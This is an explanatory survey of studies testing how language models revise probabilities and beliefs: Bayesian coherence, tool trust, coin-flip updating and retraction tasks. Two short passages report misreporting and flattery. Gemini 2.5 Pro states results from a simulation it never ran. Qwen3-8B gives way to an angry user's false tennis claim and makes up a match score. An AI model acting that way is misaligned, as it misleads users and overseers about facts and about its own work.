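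Even when Sonnet 4.5 questioned the retention figure in its reasoning, it still endorsed the analyst 48% of the time. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, and report that it made models skeptical of good and bad statistics alike. But in two models, the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics more than that of valid ones, by 0.39 versus 0.18 in Opus 4.5 and 0.22 versus 0.04 in GPT-5.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. In Qwen and OLMo, it increased the influence of both.

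### Scientific results, measured in decibans

Real experiments also let researchers check whether a model's updates are the right size. For *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues collected hypotheses from published biological data, for example that a certain drug makes a gene more active in a line of cancer cells. Models read up to 16 related results, one at a time, and after each gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. A hypothesis counted as true if it matched the result of an experiment the models hadn't seen.

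The researchers measured each update in decibans:

weight of evidence = 10 · log₁₀ (odds after the evidence / odds before it)

For a Bayesian, the ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, also called the Bayes factor. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, three roughly double them, and one raises them by about 26%. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the odds from 1 to 4, an update of 6 decibans. Decibans are convenient because the weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added.

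If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses it has just raised by 10 decibans should turn out true at ten times the odds of hypotheses that started at the same probability and barely moved. Igoe's team summarize this as a slope, which is 1 for well-sized updates and lower for updates that are too large. Every model scored below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, scored 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities raised its slope to 0.89. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both reasoned first, scored between those two values. On average, the models raised their probabilities after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones. But they sometimes judged the relevance of evidence differently from biologists. Opus 5, for example, gave more weight to summaries covering the whole genome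 than to specific measurements.

Two further tests held the evidence fixed. In the first, the researchers placed the same strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results. They compared the model's final belief when that result came first with the average for the three later positions. In the second, they reversed the direction of the effect in a supporting result to create a contrary one, then measured the update from each result alone and from both together. If the separate updates were +8 and −5 decibans, for example, the joint update should be +3.

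| Model | Effect of putting the result first | Gap between the joint update and the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | +0.69 decibans | 7.54 decibans |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| The same model after training, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.26 |

The position effects are small. Putting the result first raised the odds by 17% in Qwen3 without reasoning and lowered them by 6% in Opus 5. The gaps are larger, at least in Qwen3, where the gap of 7.54 decibans is a 5.7-fold difference in the odds.

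Position effects are clear errors, because the order carried no information. The gaps between the joint update and the sum of the separate updates are harder to judge, because the weights of two results should add up only if the results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. A reader who sees opposite results from what looks like the same experiment might reasonably distrust both, and the joint update would then differ from the sum.

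### When a tool's output should overrule an answer

The output of a calculator or search engine is also testimony, and a model that already has an answer must decide how much weight to give it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, derive a threshold for this. Let η be the log odds of the correct answer before the tool is used, and M the log odds that the tool's output would lead to if the model relied on it entirely. M varies because outputs vary. The model gives the tool a weight λ between 0 and 1 and ends up with log odds

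z = (1 − λ)·η + λ·M

The penalty is −ln P(correct answer), which equals ln(1 + e^(−z)). If L(λ) is its expected value, then differentiating gives

L′(λ) = −E[(M − η) / (1 + e^z)]

L″(λ) = E[(M − η)² · e^z / (1 + e^z)²] ≥ 0

At λ = 0, z equals η, so the first line becomes

L′(0) = −(1 − p)·(E[M] − η)

where p is the initial probability of the correct answer. If η is at least E[M], the expected penalty doesn't fall as the tool starts to gain weight. Because the second derivative is never negative, it can't fall later either, so the best weight is zero. If η is below E[M], giving the tool some weight helps. The threshold is therefore η = E[M].

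Suppose using a tool gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 in 80% of cases and 0.01 in the other 20%. The average log odds are 0.8 × 2.94 + 0.2 × (−4.60), or 1.44, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81. A model that already gives the correct answer a probability higher than 0.81 should ignore the tool, even though the tool is usually right.

The result assumes that revision is a compromise between two verdicts, so a tool that weakly supports the model's answer lowers the model's confidence. A Bayesian would add the log odds from independent evidence, so the same weak support would raise confidence. Using the threshold also requires knowing the correct answer, so researchers can use it to analyze results but a model can't apply it directly.

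Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on three open models that could run Python and search Wikipedia, estimating E[M] from similar cases. Tools raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's probability of the correct answer by 17 points on average. But when its initial confidence was above the threshold, using a tool turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of cases, compared with 0.5% at or below it. Part of this difference arises because only a model that starts out right can lose a correct answer. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the updates among questions of similar difficulty. In the above-threshold cases, the probability of the correct answer fell from above 50% to below it 15.3% of the time, compared with 10.2% expected by chance.

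The tool was often not at fault. On one question, the model first picked the right option, which combined two equivalent expressions. Python then correctly computed the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85, and the model switched to an option that listed only that number.

In a final experiment, the researchers took high-confidence cases in which a tool had misled a model, reduced the misleading point to a short clue, and presented that clue in different ways. Averaged over the three models, the clue changed the answer 49.8% of the time when presented as a tool's report and 44.1% when presented as reference information. Adding a warning that tools can be wrong lowered the rate for the tool's report to 19.1%, which is reasonable because the warning is evidence that the source is less reliable. The clue changed the answer most often, 69.2% of the time, when the prompt named no source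 and said only that the model's earlier reasoning might have overlooked it. That wording gives no reason to trust the clue, so this result looks more like deference to how the clue was presented than justified trust. These rates apply only to cases chosen because a model had already gone wrong.

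## Tests of model updates against Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the exact size of an update, given a prior and a likelihood ratio. Some researchers take both from the model, to test whether it is internally consistent. They record the probabilities it assigns to each claim and each piece of evidence, then check whether its updates fit those numbers. Others use a situation where they can calculate the correct posterior (the probability after the evidence), such as a series of flips of a biased coin, and compare the model's answer with it. A consistent model can still be wrong, because it could follow Bayes' rule perfectly from the false assumption that a coin is due to land tails after several heads, and so predict the next flip badly.

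### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues test internal consistency with a score they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They had GPT-4o write test material in ten categories, such as novelists, each with at least five candidate answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. To compare two novelists, they take three measurements, each in a fresh run of the model:

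1. For the prior ratio, they end the prompt with "My favourite author is" and record the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare".
2. For the likelihood ratio, they complete that sentence with each name in turn and record how probable the model then makes the evidence, "I prefer reading social observers".
3. For the posterior ratio, they put the evidence first and record the probabilities of the two names again.

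They then calculate two updates:

expected update = ln [ P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare) ]

observed update = (log odds after the evidence) − (log odds before it)

For a perfect Bayesian, the two are equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over all the comparisons, 6,460 for each model.

Suppose a model gives Austen a probability of 0.02 and Shakespeare 0.08. The odds of Austen over Shakespeare are 0.25, and the log odds are −1.39. The model makes the sentence about social observers eight times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, so the expected update is ln 8, or 2.08. Bayes' rule would raise the odds to 0.25 × 8 = 2 and put Austen ahead. But after reading the sentence, the model gives Austen 0.041 and Shakespeare 0.058, which makes the odds 0.71 and the log odds −0.35. The observed update is 1.04, half the right size, and Shakespeare still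 leads. Now suppose the model halves every other update too:

| Evidence (invented figures) | Expected update | Observed update |
|---|---|---|
| "I prefer reading social observers" | +2.08 | +1.04 |
| "I prefer reading tragedies in verse" | −3.00 | −1.50 |
| "I prefer reading witty dialogue" | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| "I prefer reading old books" | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible score. Only the slope of the line, 0.5, shows that the updates are too small.

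Imran's group tested base models from five families. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Across models, it had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Larger models also moved in the expected direction more often, but even the best did so in only 76% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model had a slope below 1, and the slopes the researchers list for ten of the models ranged from 0.30 to 0.48.

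Those slopes somewhat exaggerate the shortfall, because scatter in the data also flattens a fitted line. Dividing each slope by the model's correlation coefficient removes that effect and gives the ratio of the spread of the observed updates to the spread of the expected ones. This ratio is between 0.50 and 0.74, so the observed updates are still smaller than expected. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but they found that the slope was lowest for the least probable evidence. The expected updates may be too large, rather than the observed ones too small, because the evidence is often a long phrase and small differences in the probability of each token add up.

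The researchers chose a correlation because an error measure gives good scores to uninformative models. If a model gave every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero, so it would have no error. The researchers suspect that this kind of problem explains why Fluri and colleagues, who used an error measure, found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

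A model could predict text well and still score low. Any text predictor obeys the rules of probability when the sentences stay in the same order, but the coefficient tests whether the model treats "Austen, then social observers" and "social observers, then Austen" as the same information. People may write the two orders for different reasons, so even a perfect predictor of human writing might not score 1. The sentences also report a speaker's tastes, and the test doesn't cover assistants or models that reason before answering.

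### Bets that a model is sure to lose

Bayes' rule applies only to numbers that form a probability distribution, and a model's stated probabilities may not form one. One way to check is to treat each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The probabilities are incoherent if some combination of bets at those prices makes a profit whatever happens. Philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book.

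In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in a separate session for each question, how likely the next day's return was to fall within a given range. GPT-OSS-120B once gave a probability of 0.4000 to a range just below zero, 0.3833 to the adjoining range above it, and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A trader who staked a third of a unit on each part and a third against the whole would gain (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock's return.

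The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

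Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, and adding a news headline also increased it. An extra statement can therefore make a model's probabilities for related events less consistent with each other. But Andrews and Sarkar mostly sampled answers at temperature 1, so some of the incoherence may be chance variation between sessions.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared answers from separate chats with answers from a single chat, using 30 scenarios about future events and the models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, even though the second probability can't be higher than the first. For nearly every combination of model and probability rule, answers from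 separate chats violated the rule more than 50% of the time. Within a single chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

The rates for separate chats are hard to interpret because Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy, however small, and sampled the answers at temperature 0.7. Some of their paired questions also weren't exact equivalents. One pair asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" a set of voting rules, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. In a single chat, the model's coherence may depend on its earlier answers being in view, since a model that can see it has just said 35% can subtract to get 65% for the opposite.

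### Drift in successive answers

A rational agent's credence equals the average of its possible later credences, so it shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model meets this condition by having it answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Those answers contain no new information about the world. The probability of each option may change within a run, but its average over many runs should stay the same.

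In Llama 3.1 8B, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five separately drawn answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift, as did finetuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. Kim's team found similar improvements in OLMo 3 7B.

Stability did not make the probabilities more accurate. On CommonsenseQA questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but it picked the right option only 50% of the time under the distribution it settled into without the extra answers. One possible reason is that the prompt's sample output had a mixture of letters, which might have encouraged variety, though Kim and colleagues say that the models used the sample only to learn the format. They also stress that the absence of drift is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian updating. For example, a model that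 ignored all evidence would never drift.

### A coin described in words and a coin observed

The correct posterior is easy to calculate for coin flips. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, then after n flips with h heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After five heads in 20 flips, for example, it is 6/22, or about 0.27.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the probabilities that small open models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave to "heads" and "tails" without reasoning first. Before seeing any evidence, all of the models favored heads. The researchers then added a sentence saying that X% of flips come up heads. A listener who trusted the speaker would put the probability of heads at X%. The base models mostly ignored the statement and kept giving heads about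 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned versions came closer to X%, especially when X was 0 or 100, but still leaned towards heads. Size made little difference in the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

In another experiment, Gupta's team replaced the statement with a list of flips. Three flips substantially improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, and more flips improved them further, although some error remained even with 100. In these models, examples had more influence than a statement summarizing them, perhaps because a list of flips has the same form as the answer, so a model can do well by continuing the pattern. After five heads in 20 flips, copying the observed frequency gives 0.25, very close to the Bayesian 0.27, so the test can hardly distinguish Bayesian updating from copying.

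The researchers also changed the coin's bias from 75% heads to 25% halfway through a series of 100 flips. Standard Bayesian updating adapted more slowly than the models did, so they fitted a version that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ each time a new one arrives. A γ of 1 keeps every flip at full weight. Instruction tuning lowered γ from 0.88 to 0.47 in Llama and raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had a γ of 0.31.

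Gupta and colleagues describe the models' updating as Bayesian with a slight discount on earlier flips, but for some models the discount is severe. After many flips, the latest one determines a share of 1 − γ of the estimate, where γ is the discount factor. This share is 12% for base Llama and 53% for its instruction-tuned version, which therefore gives the latest flip more weight than all the earlier ones combined. Some discounting is reasonable if the coin might have changed, but one flip is very weak evidence that it has.

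### BayesBench: finding a pattern and using it

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) presented the evidence over several turns of a conversation. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and read the probabilities of the answer options directly, without letting the models reason. In the coin task, a model saw one flip per turn for 100 turns. All the models tended to update in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently overshot, moving towards 0 or 100% when the Bayesian answer was still moderate. Presenting the flips in a single prompt changed the results noticeably for the smaller models and less for the larger ones.

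A harder task tested separately whether a model could find a pattern and whether it could use it. The model read 50 film ratings by an unknown user, judged which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Samanta's team measured the error in each answer as the share of probability that would have to move to match the Bayesian answer. From Llama 3B to Llama 70B, the error fell from 61% to 45% for the user's type but rose from 28% to 53% for the rating.

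The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the prompt contained only each type's average rating of a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. But a medical task gave a similar result. The strongest models assigned about 80% probability to a patient's true style of reporting, such as exaggerating or playing down symptoms. Even when patients reported accurately, though, the seven models misjudged between 54% and 95% of the cases labeled urgent, often rating them as emergencies.

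### The effect of reasoning and code

Filbry's team tested models that could reason before answering. In their ProteinWorld task, the prompt describes eight invented proteins, the distribution of each protein's properties, and six possible experiments. It also gives the prior probabilities and the results so far, and the model has to state the posterior. The team calculated the correct answer independently. They also used 20 Questions to test internal consistency, comparing a model's probabilities for each animal with those implied by its judgments about single questions.

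Without reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 35B) violated Bayes' rule in both tasks. Their final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. In one small example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining proteins were 0.967 and 0.033, or odds of 29 to 1. Gemma 4 31B ranked the two correctly but gave 0.643 and 0.357, or 1.8 to 1. On a log scale, it had moved only about a sixth of the way from even odds to the correct odds. With reasoning, it gave exactly the right probabilities.

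Reasoning greatly improved the updates of all three models that supported it. In the standard ProteinWorld problems, they came close to the correct posterior no matter how many results they had read, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian agent. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. The improvement was smaller in 20 Questions, though Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

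Filbry and colleagues also wrote harder problems that have no exact formula, so that solving them requires a simulation. Here are Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one of them:

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
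| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified the need for a simulation, then reported results from one it hadn't run. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from averages and ruled out two proteins entirely, an error that no later evidence could correct. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 0.015 of every value.

### A proposed law of updating

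Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, proposed a single formula for how assistants revise their stated probabilities:

log q₁(i) = α · [log q₀(i) + log b(i)] + c

Here q₀(i) and q₁(i) are the probabilities of answer i before and after the evidence, b(i) is how strongly the evidence supports that answer, and c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula is Bayes' rule when α is 1, and a higher α makes the final probabilities more extreme than the rule allows. Because α multiplies the prior as well as the evidence, a high value doesn't by itself show that a model overrates new information.

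In the first version of the paper, Farmer and colleagues described this as a consistent law. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions from four benchmarks, read the results of a check on their answers, and gave new probabilities. The average α was 1.163, which the researchers called near-Bayesian. They also proved that repeated updates on the same evidence settle only if α is below 1. When GPT-4 revised its answers seven times, α fell from 0.84 to 0.54, which they took as a sign of long-run stability.

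The size of α depends on the weight the researchers give the verified answer. They set it at 0.9 and divided the rest among the other options. With four options and no initial preference, an α of 1.163 means that the model assigns the verified answer a probability of 94% instead of the 90% given by Bayes' rule. If the researchers had set the weight at 0.99, the same response would have produced an α of 0.67, and the model would have appeared to update too little.

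Stability isn't always desirable either. A Bayesian should grow more confident with each independent check that agrees. If α were fixed at 0.75, the log odds could never exceed three times the weight of one check, however many agreed.

In a later version, Farmer and colleagues present the formula as a description of the data and say that α varies with the prompt and with how they turn the evidence into numbers. In one comparison, it ranged from 1.03 with a baseline prompt to 1.26 with aggressive scaling of the evidence. They repeated the multi-step test with GPT-5.2, keeping the procedure fixed, and still saw differences between steps, though these varied a lot between questions. The overall average is still 1.163. This leaves a roughly straight-line relationship on the log scale, which is useful for comparing prompts but doesn't show how close a model is to Bayes' rule.

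### Why some studies find updates too small and others too large

| Task | Models and measure | Standard of comparison | Size of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relating a speaker's tastes to a favorite author | Base models up to 15 billion parameters, probabilities of phrases | The model's own likelihoods | Too small |
| A coin's bias stated in words | Small base models, probability of the next word | The stated bias | Close to zero |
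| Coin flips in a conversation | Assistants of 3 to 70 billion parameters, probabilities of options | Calculated posterior | Too small in small models, often too large in larger ones |
| Invented proteins, no reasoning | Open assistants, stated probabilities | Calculated posterior | Wrong in both directions |
| Invented proteins, with reasoning | Recent open assistants, stated probabilities | Calculated posterior | Nearly correct |
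| Checked answers to exam questions | GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated probabilities | Weights chosen by the researchers | Slightly too large |

These results mostly don't contradict each other, because they come from different models judged by different standards. For example, a slope below 1 meant that updates were too large in Igoe's study of biological results, which judged updates by how often the hypotheses turned out true, but too small in Imran's test.

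Post-training probably accounts for part of the difference. Imran's team tested base versions of Qwen 2.5 at about 3 and 14 billion parameters, while Samanta's tested post-trained assistant versions at about the same sizes. Samanta and colleagues point out that OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards.

The wording of the question may matter as much. Samanta's team asked the models to predict the next flip and took the probability of "heads" as an estimate of the coin's bias. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads. An assistant trained to give correct answers might put nearly all its probability on heads even if it represents the bias accurately. The larger models may likewise have chosen the most likely film rating instead of spreading their probability over all the ratings. Asking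 for the coin's bias as a percentage would help show whether a model had misjudged the bias or was giving its best guess for the next flip.

A model can also update both too much and too little on the same task. The instruction-tuned Llama in Gupta's experiment gave too much weight to the latest flip and too little to the earlier ones, so a test could show either error, depending on which flips the researchers varied.

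### Stated probability problems and ordinary assertions

A ProteinWorld prompt contains the prior, everything needed to calculate the likelihoods, and a request for the posterior. The model has to recognize a textbook problem and work through it. A user who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia supplies none of this. To respond as a Bayesian, the model would have to treat the sentence as evidence, estimate how often such a user would write it if it were false, and combine that estimate with its prior confidence in the claim. It would then have to use the result to answer a question that doesn't mention probability. A model could solve every ProteinWorld problem and still fail at any of these steps.

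Filbry's results are consistent with this, since reasoning helped the models less in 20 Questions, where they had to supply the likelihoods themselves, than in ProteinWorld, where the prompt supplied them. But even 20 Questions asked for probabilities explicitly, and the models had no reason to doubt the source of the answers.

Models also fail to use information they have. Qwen3.5-27B could name the more reliable of Zhang's two observers but hardly favored that observer's account. A direct test would present the same facts twice, once as a probability problem and once as an ordinary conversation in which one person contradicts another. If a model calculated the right posterior in the problem but ignored the speaker's record in the conversation, this would show that it can do the calculation but fails to apply Bayes' rule in conversation.

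## Tests of what happens when a statement is withdrawn

When a speaker withdraws a statement, whether to keep a conclusion drawn from it depends on what else supports that conclusion. If two colleagues say a meeting is on Tuesday and one later admits to guessing, the other's word still supports Tuesday, but nothing would support it if the guesser had been the only source. A model therefore has to work out what the remaining evidence supports, because always keeping its answer after a retraction, or always dropping it, will sometimes be wrong.

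Truth-maintenance systems, programs that Jon Doyle described in 1979, do this by recording the reasons for each conclusion. *From Events to Reasoning* (2026) sets out the rule: a conclusion stays as long as one unaffected justification remains. A model can go wrong in several ways, and each breaks a different formal requirement:

| What the model does after p is withdrawn | Requirement it breaks |
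|---|---|
| Drops a conclusion that the remaining statements imply | Closure |
| Starts to believe that p, or something that rested on p, is false | Inclusion, which for contraction means adding no new beliefs |
| Drops a belief that had nothing to do with p | Minimal change |
| Keeps a conclusion that only p supported | The justification rule of truth maintenance |

*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) lists Closure and Inclusion among the principles of contraction, and *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes minimal change as the core idea behind the AGM postulates. The justification rule has to come from outside AGM, because an AGM belief set does not record which beliefs depend on which. The theory therefore allows an agent to give up a premise and keep what it inferred from it.

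### Choosing a candidate

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests what a model does when a statement is withdrawn. The model reads an instruction to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then writes 'Withdraw "B has priority"' and repeats the question. The answer should still be B, who has the highest score. In a contrasting case, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so withdrawing B's priority should change the answer from B to A.

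In general, if E₀ is the initial evidence and R is the part withdrawn, the correct answer is whatever follows from the remaining evidence, E₁ = E₀ \ R. The candidate task also needs the default assumption that nobody has priority unless a statement gives it to them. The contrasting case depends on this default, because A wins only if B has no priority. When B has the highest score, B wins with or without priority, so a model that is unsure about B's priority should still choose B. Keeping B should therefore be the easier case.

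The researchers tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. They adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and says where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The original evidence and the model's first answer stayed in the conversation after the withdrawal. The models then either answered directly or wrote a brief reason first.

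| Average accuracy | Before withdrawal | Direct, answer should stay | Direct, answer should change | Brief reason, answer should stay | Brief reason, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

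On candidate selection, the models did far worse in the case that should have been easier. The average was 46.7%, but results varied widely between models. When answering directly, Qwen3-32B kept the right candidate 97.8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 91.1%, while Qwen3-14B did so 17.1% of the time, Mistral 7B 5.4%, and the two OLMo models less than 1%. When the models gave a brief reason, Qwen3-14B rose to 97.5%, but Mistral 7B rose only to 9.0%.

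The 93.1% for changed answers is weak evidence that the models compared the scores again. A model that excluded B and chose the higher-scoring of the other two options would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay the same. OLMo 3 7B fits that pattern almost exactly, with 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay the same. Some written reasons show the same mistake. In one case, the scores were 701 for U, 774 for X and 837 for S, and the user withdrew S's priority. Gemma 3 27B correctly stated that it should now go by score, but then wrote that "X has the highest score at 774". The rule and the scores still implied S, so this breaks Closure.

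Results on the other datasets are harder to interpret. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, whenever the answer should change, it should change to "unknown", so a model that answers "unknown" after every withdrawal gets those cases right. The withdrawn premise can also be irrelevant. In the researchers' example for FOLIO, the conclusion is that Milo the cat is an animal, and the user withdraws the premise that Anna is a teacher. A model that then gives up the conclusion violates minimal change by dropping an unrelated belief, which is a different error from overlooking a second line of support. FOLIO's 500 test cases are also variants of only 24 originals, so they are less varied than 500 independent cases would be.

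Models also violated Inclusion on ProofWriter. In one case, the user withdrew every statement that implied the bald eagle was blue. Qwen3-32B reasoned that the statement could no longer be derived, then answered "false" instead of "unknown". The models were right only about half the time on this dataset even before the withdrawal, so many of their later errors may come from weak logical reasoning in general.

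### Instructions, blocked attention and finetuning

The models seem to need more than a reminder to look at the evidence again. Park and colleagues tried 13 instructions on five of the models. When the answer should stay the same, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised direct accuracy by 3.2 points on average, while general advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points. On candidate selection the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on mentioning the remaining evidence.

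The models might instead have been reacting to their own earlier answer. To test this, the researchers stopped the final token of the prompt from attending to (drawing information from) the original evidence, the earlier answer or both. On candidate selection, when the answer should stay the same, blocking the earlier answer changed average accuracy by only 0.9 points, while blocking the evidence lowered it by 12.3. On FOLIO, neither made much difference. On bAbI, blocking both lowered accuracy by 39.3 points, far more than blocking either alone.

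These results don't establish what the models relied on, because other tokens already contained information from the blocked ones and the researchers let the later tokens of the answer attend to everything. The averages also hide opposite effects. Blocking the earlier answer raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on candidate selection by 22.2 points and lowered Gemma 3 4B's by 17.9.

A model's earlier answers seem to affect its later ones in some settings. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models that answer questions about a video as clues arrive one at a time. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers didn't improve its accuracy, which was 58.0% before the instruction and 54.7% after. Deleting or masking the earlier replies worked about as well as having the user point out which answers were wrong.

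Finetuning had much larger effects than instructions. Park's team trained five models on the correct answers for one dataset at a time. In cases where the answer should stay the same, accuracy on that dataset rose by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, and reached about 99% on candidate selection. But every training example for candidate selection withdrew the priority, so a model could score perfectly by learning to pick the highest-scoring candidate whenever the question was asked a second time. A test that withdrew something irrelevant and left the priority in force would show whether the models had learned this shortcut.

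Little of the improvement carried over to other tasks. After training on candidate selection alone, the models became more accurate in cases where the answer should stay the same, by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter. Llama 3.1 8B, however, got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO.

### What "withdraw" may suggest to a listener

In ordinary conversation, people seldom take back a remark and repeat their question unless they expect a different answer. The word "withdraw" is also ambiguous in a task about candidates, because a candidate who withdraws leaves the race. On this view, the models' answers fit a reasonable reading of the request that the researchers hadn't intended, and the low scores aren't evidence of a failure to revise beliefs.

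Models can treat a user's dissatisfaction as proof of a mistake. In an exchange reported in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), Qwen3-8B correctly answered that Novak Djokovic won the 2021 Australian Open. When the user angrily insisted that Alexander Zverev had won, the model apologized, agreed and gave a score for a final between the two. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that Mistral's performance after a user signaled a problem varied substantially with how the user signaled it.

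But a hint should matter only when the evidence leaves the answer open. The rule and the scores determine who wins, so a guess about why the user is asking again should make no difference. One instruction also told the models not to change an answer merely because of a withdrawal, and another told them to keep the previous answer if the evidence still supported it. These instructions had little effect, which is evidence against the idea that the models had simply misread the user's intention. The limited transfer from finetuning is also evidence against it, since a model that had learned what "withdraw" means on one task should have improved more on the others.

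Neither argument is conclusive. None of the instructions stated that the candidate could still be chosen, and the other datasets pose difficulties that would remain even if a model understood the word. A better control would be "B no longer has priority but is still a candidate". Another would be to withdraw an irrelevant remark. Half of the candidate-selection prompts contain a list of inventory numbers that has no bearing on the choice. If withdrawing one of those numbers also made models abandon B, the models would be reacting to the withdrawal itself.

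### Edited and added premises

Some tests change the premises without saying that a statement has been withdrawn. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) has small models answer a logic question, then answer it again after seeing a revised set of premises. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the edit added support for the answer, but always wrong when it removed that support or added a fact that defeated the answer. Qwen3-4B also failed every ProofWriter case in which support was removed. Qwen3-0.6B got such cases right only because it answered "uncertain" to everything after an edit.

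Qwen3-4B kept unsupported answers in Dhanda's test, which breaks the justification rule, but often dropped B in Park's, which breaks Closure. A model therefore needn't have a general tendency to keep its answers or to drop them. The comparison is rough, because Dhanda used only 20 or 30 cases per model, read the answers from label probabilities and didn't let the models reason. Removing support in Dhanda's test also always made "uncertain" the right answer, so the test couldn't show whether a model would keep a conclusion that still had other support.

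*Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an older benchmark, Belief-R, which adds premises instead of removing them and is based on a psychology experiment. A model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It concludes that she will study late. It then reads a third premise, that she will study late if the library stays open. Most people now conclude that she may or may not study late, because they take the opening hours as a further condition. If the third premise is instead about having textbooks to read, they still conclude that she will study late, because the textbooks are just another reason to study.

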